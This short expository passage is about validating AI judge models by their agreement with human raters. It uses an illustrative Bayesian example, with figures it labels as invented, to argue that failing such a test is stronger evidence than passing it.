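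Failing an agreement test is also stronger evidence about a judge than passing one. Suppose half of the judges available to a developer are adequate, and that 95% of adequate judges and 40% of inadequate ones pass a test on clear, carefully labelled cases. A judge that passes is then adequate with a probability of 0.475/0.675, or about 70%, which is a useful increase from 50%. A judge that fails is adequate with a probability of 0.025/0.325, or about 8%, which nearly rules it out. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever most adequate judges pass and many inadequate ones do too.

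A tester can measure a judge's agreement with human raters now, and anyone with the data can repeat the measurement. Many alternative standards lack this advantage. No experiment can compare a judge with what humanity would want after ideal reflection. A developer can check whether a model follows written principles, but to find out whether those principles are right, the developer would probably start by applying them to particular cases and asking people whether the results seem right.
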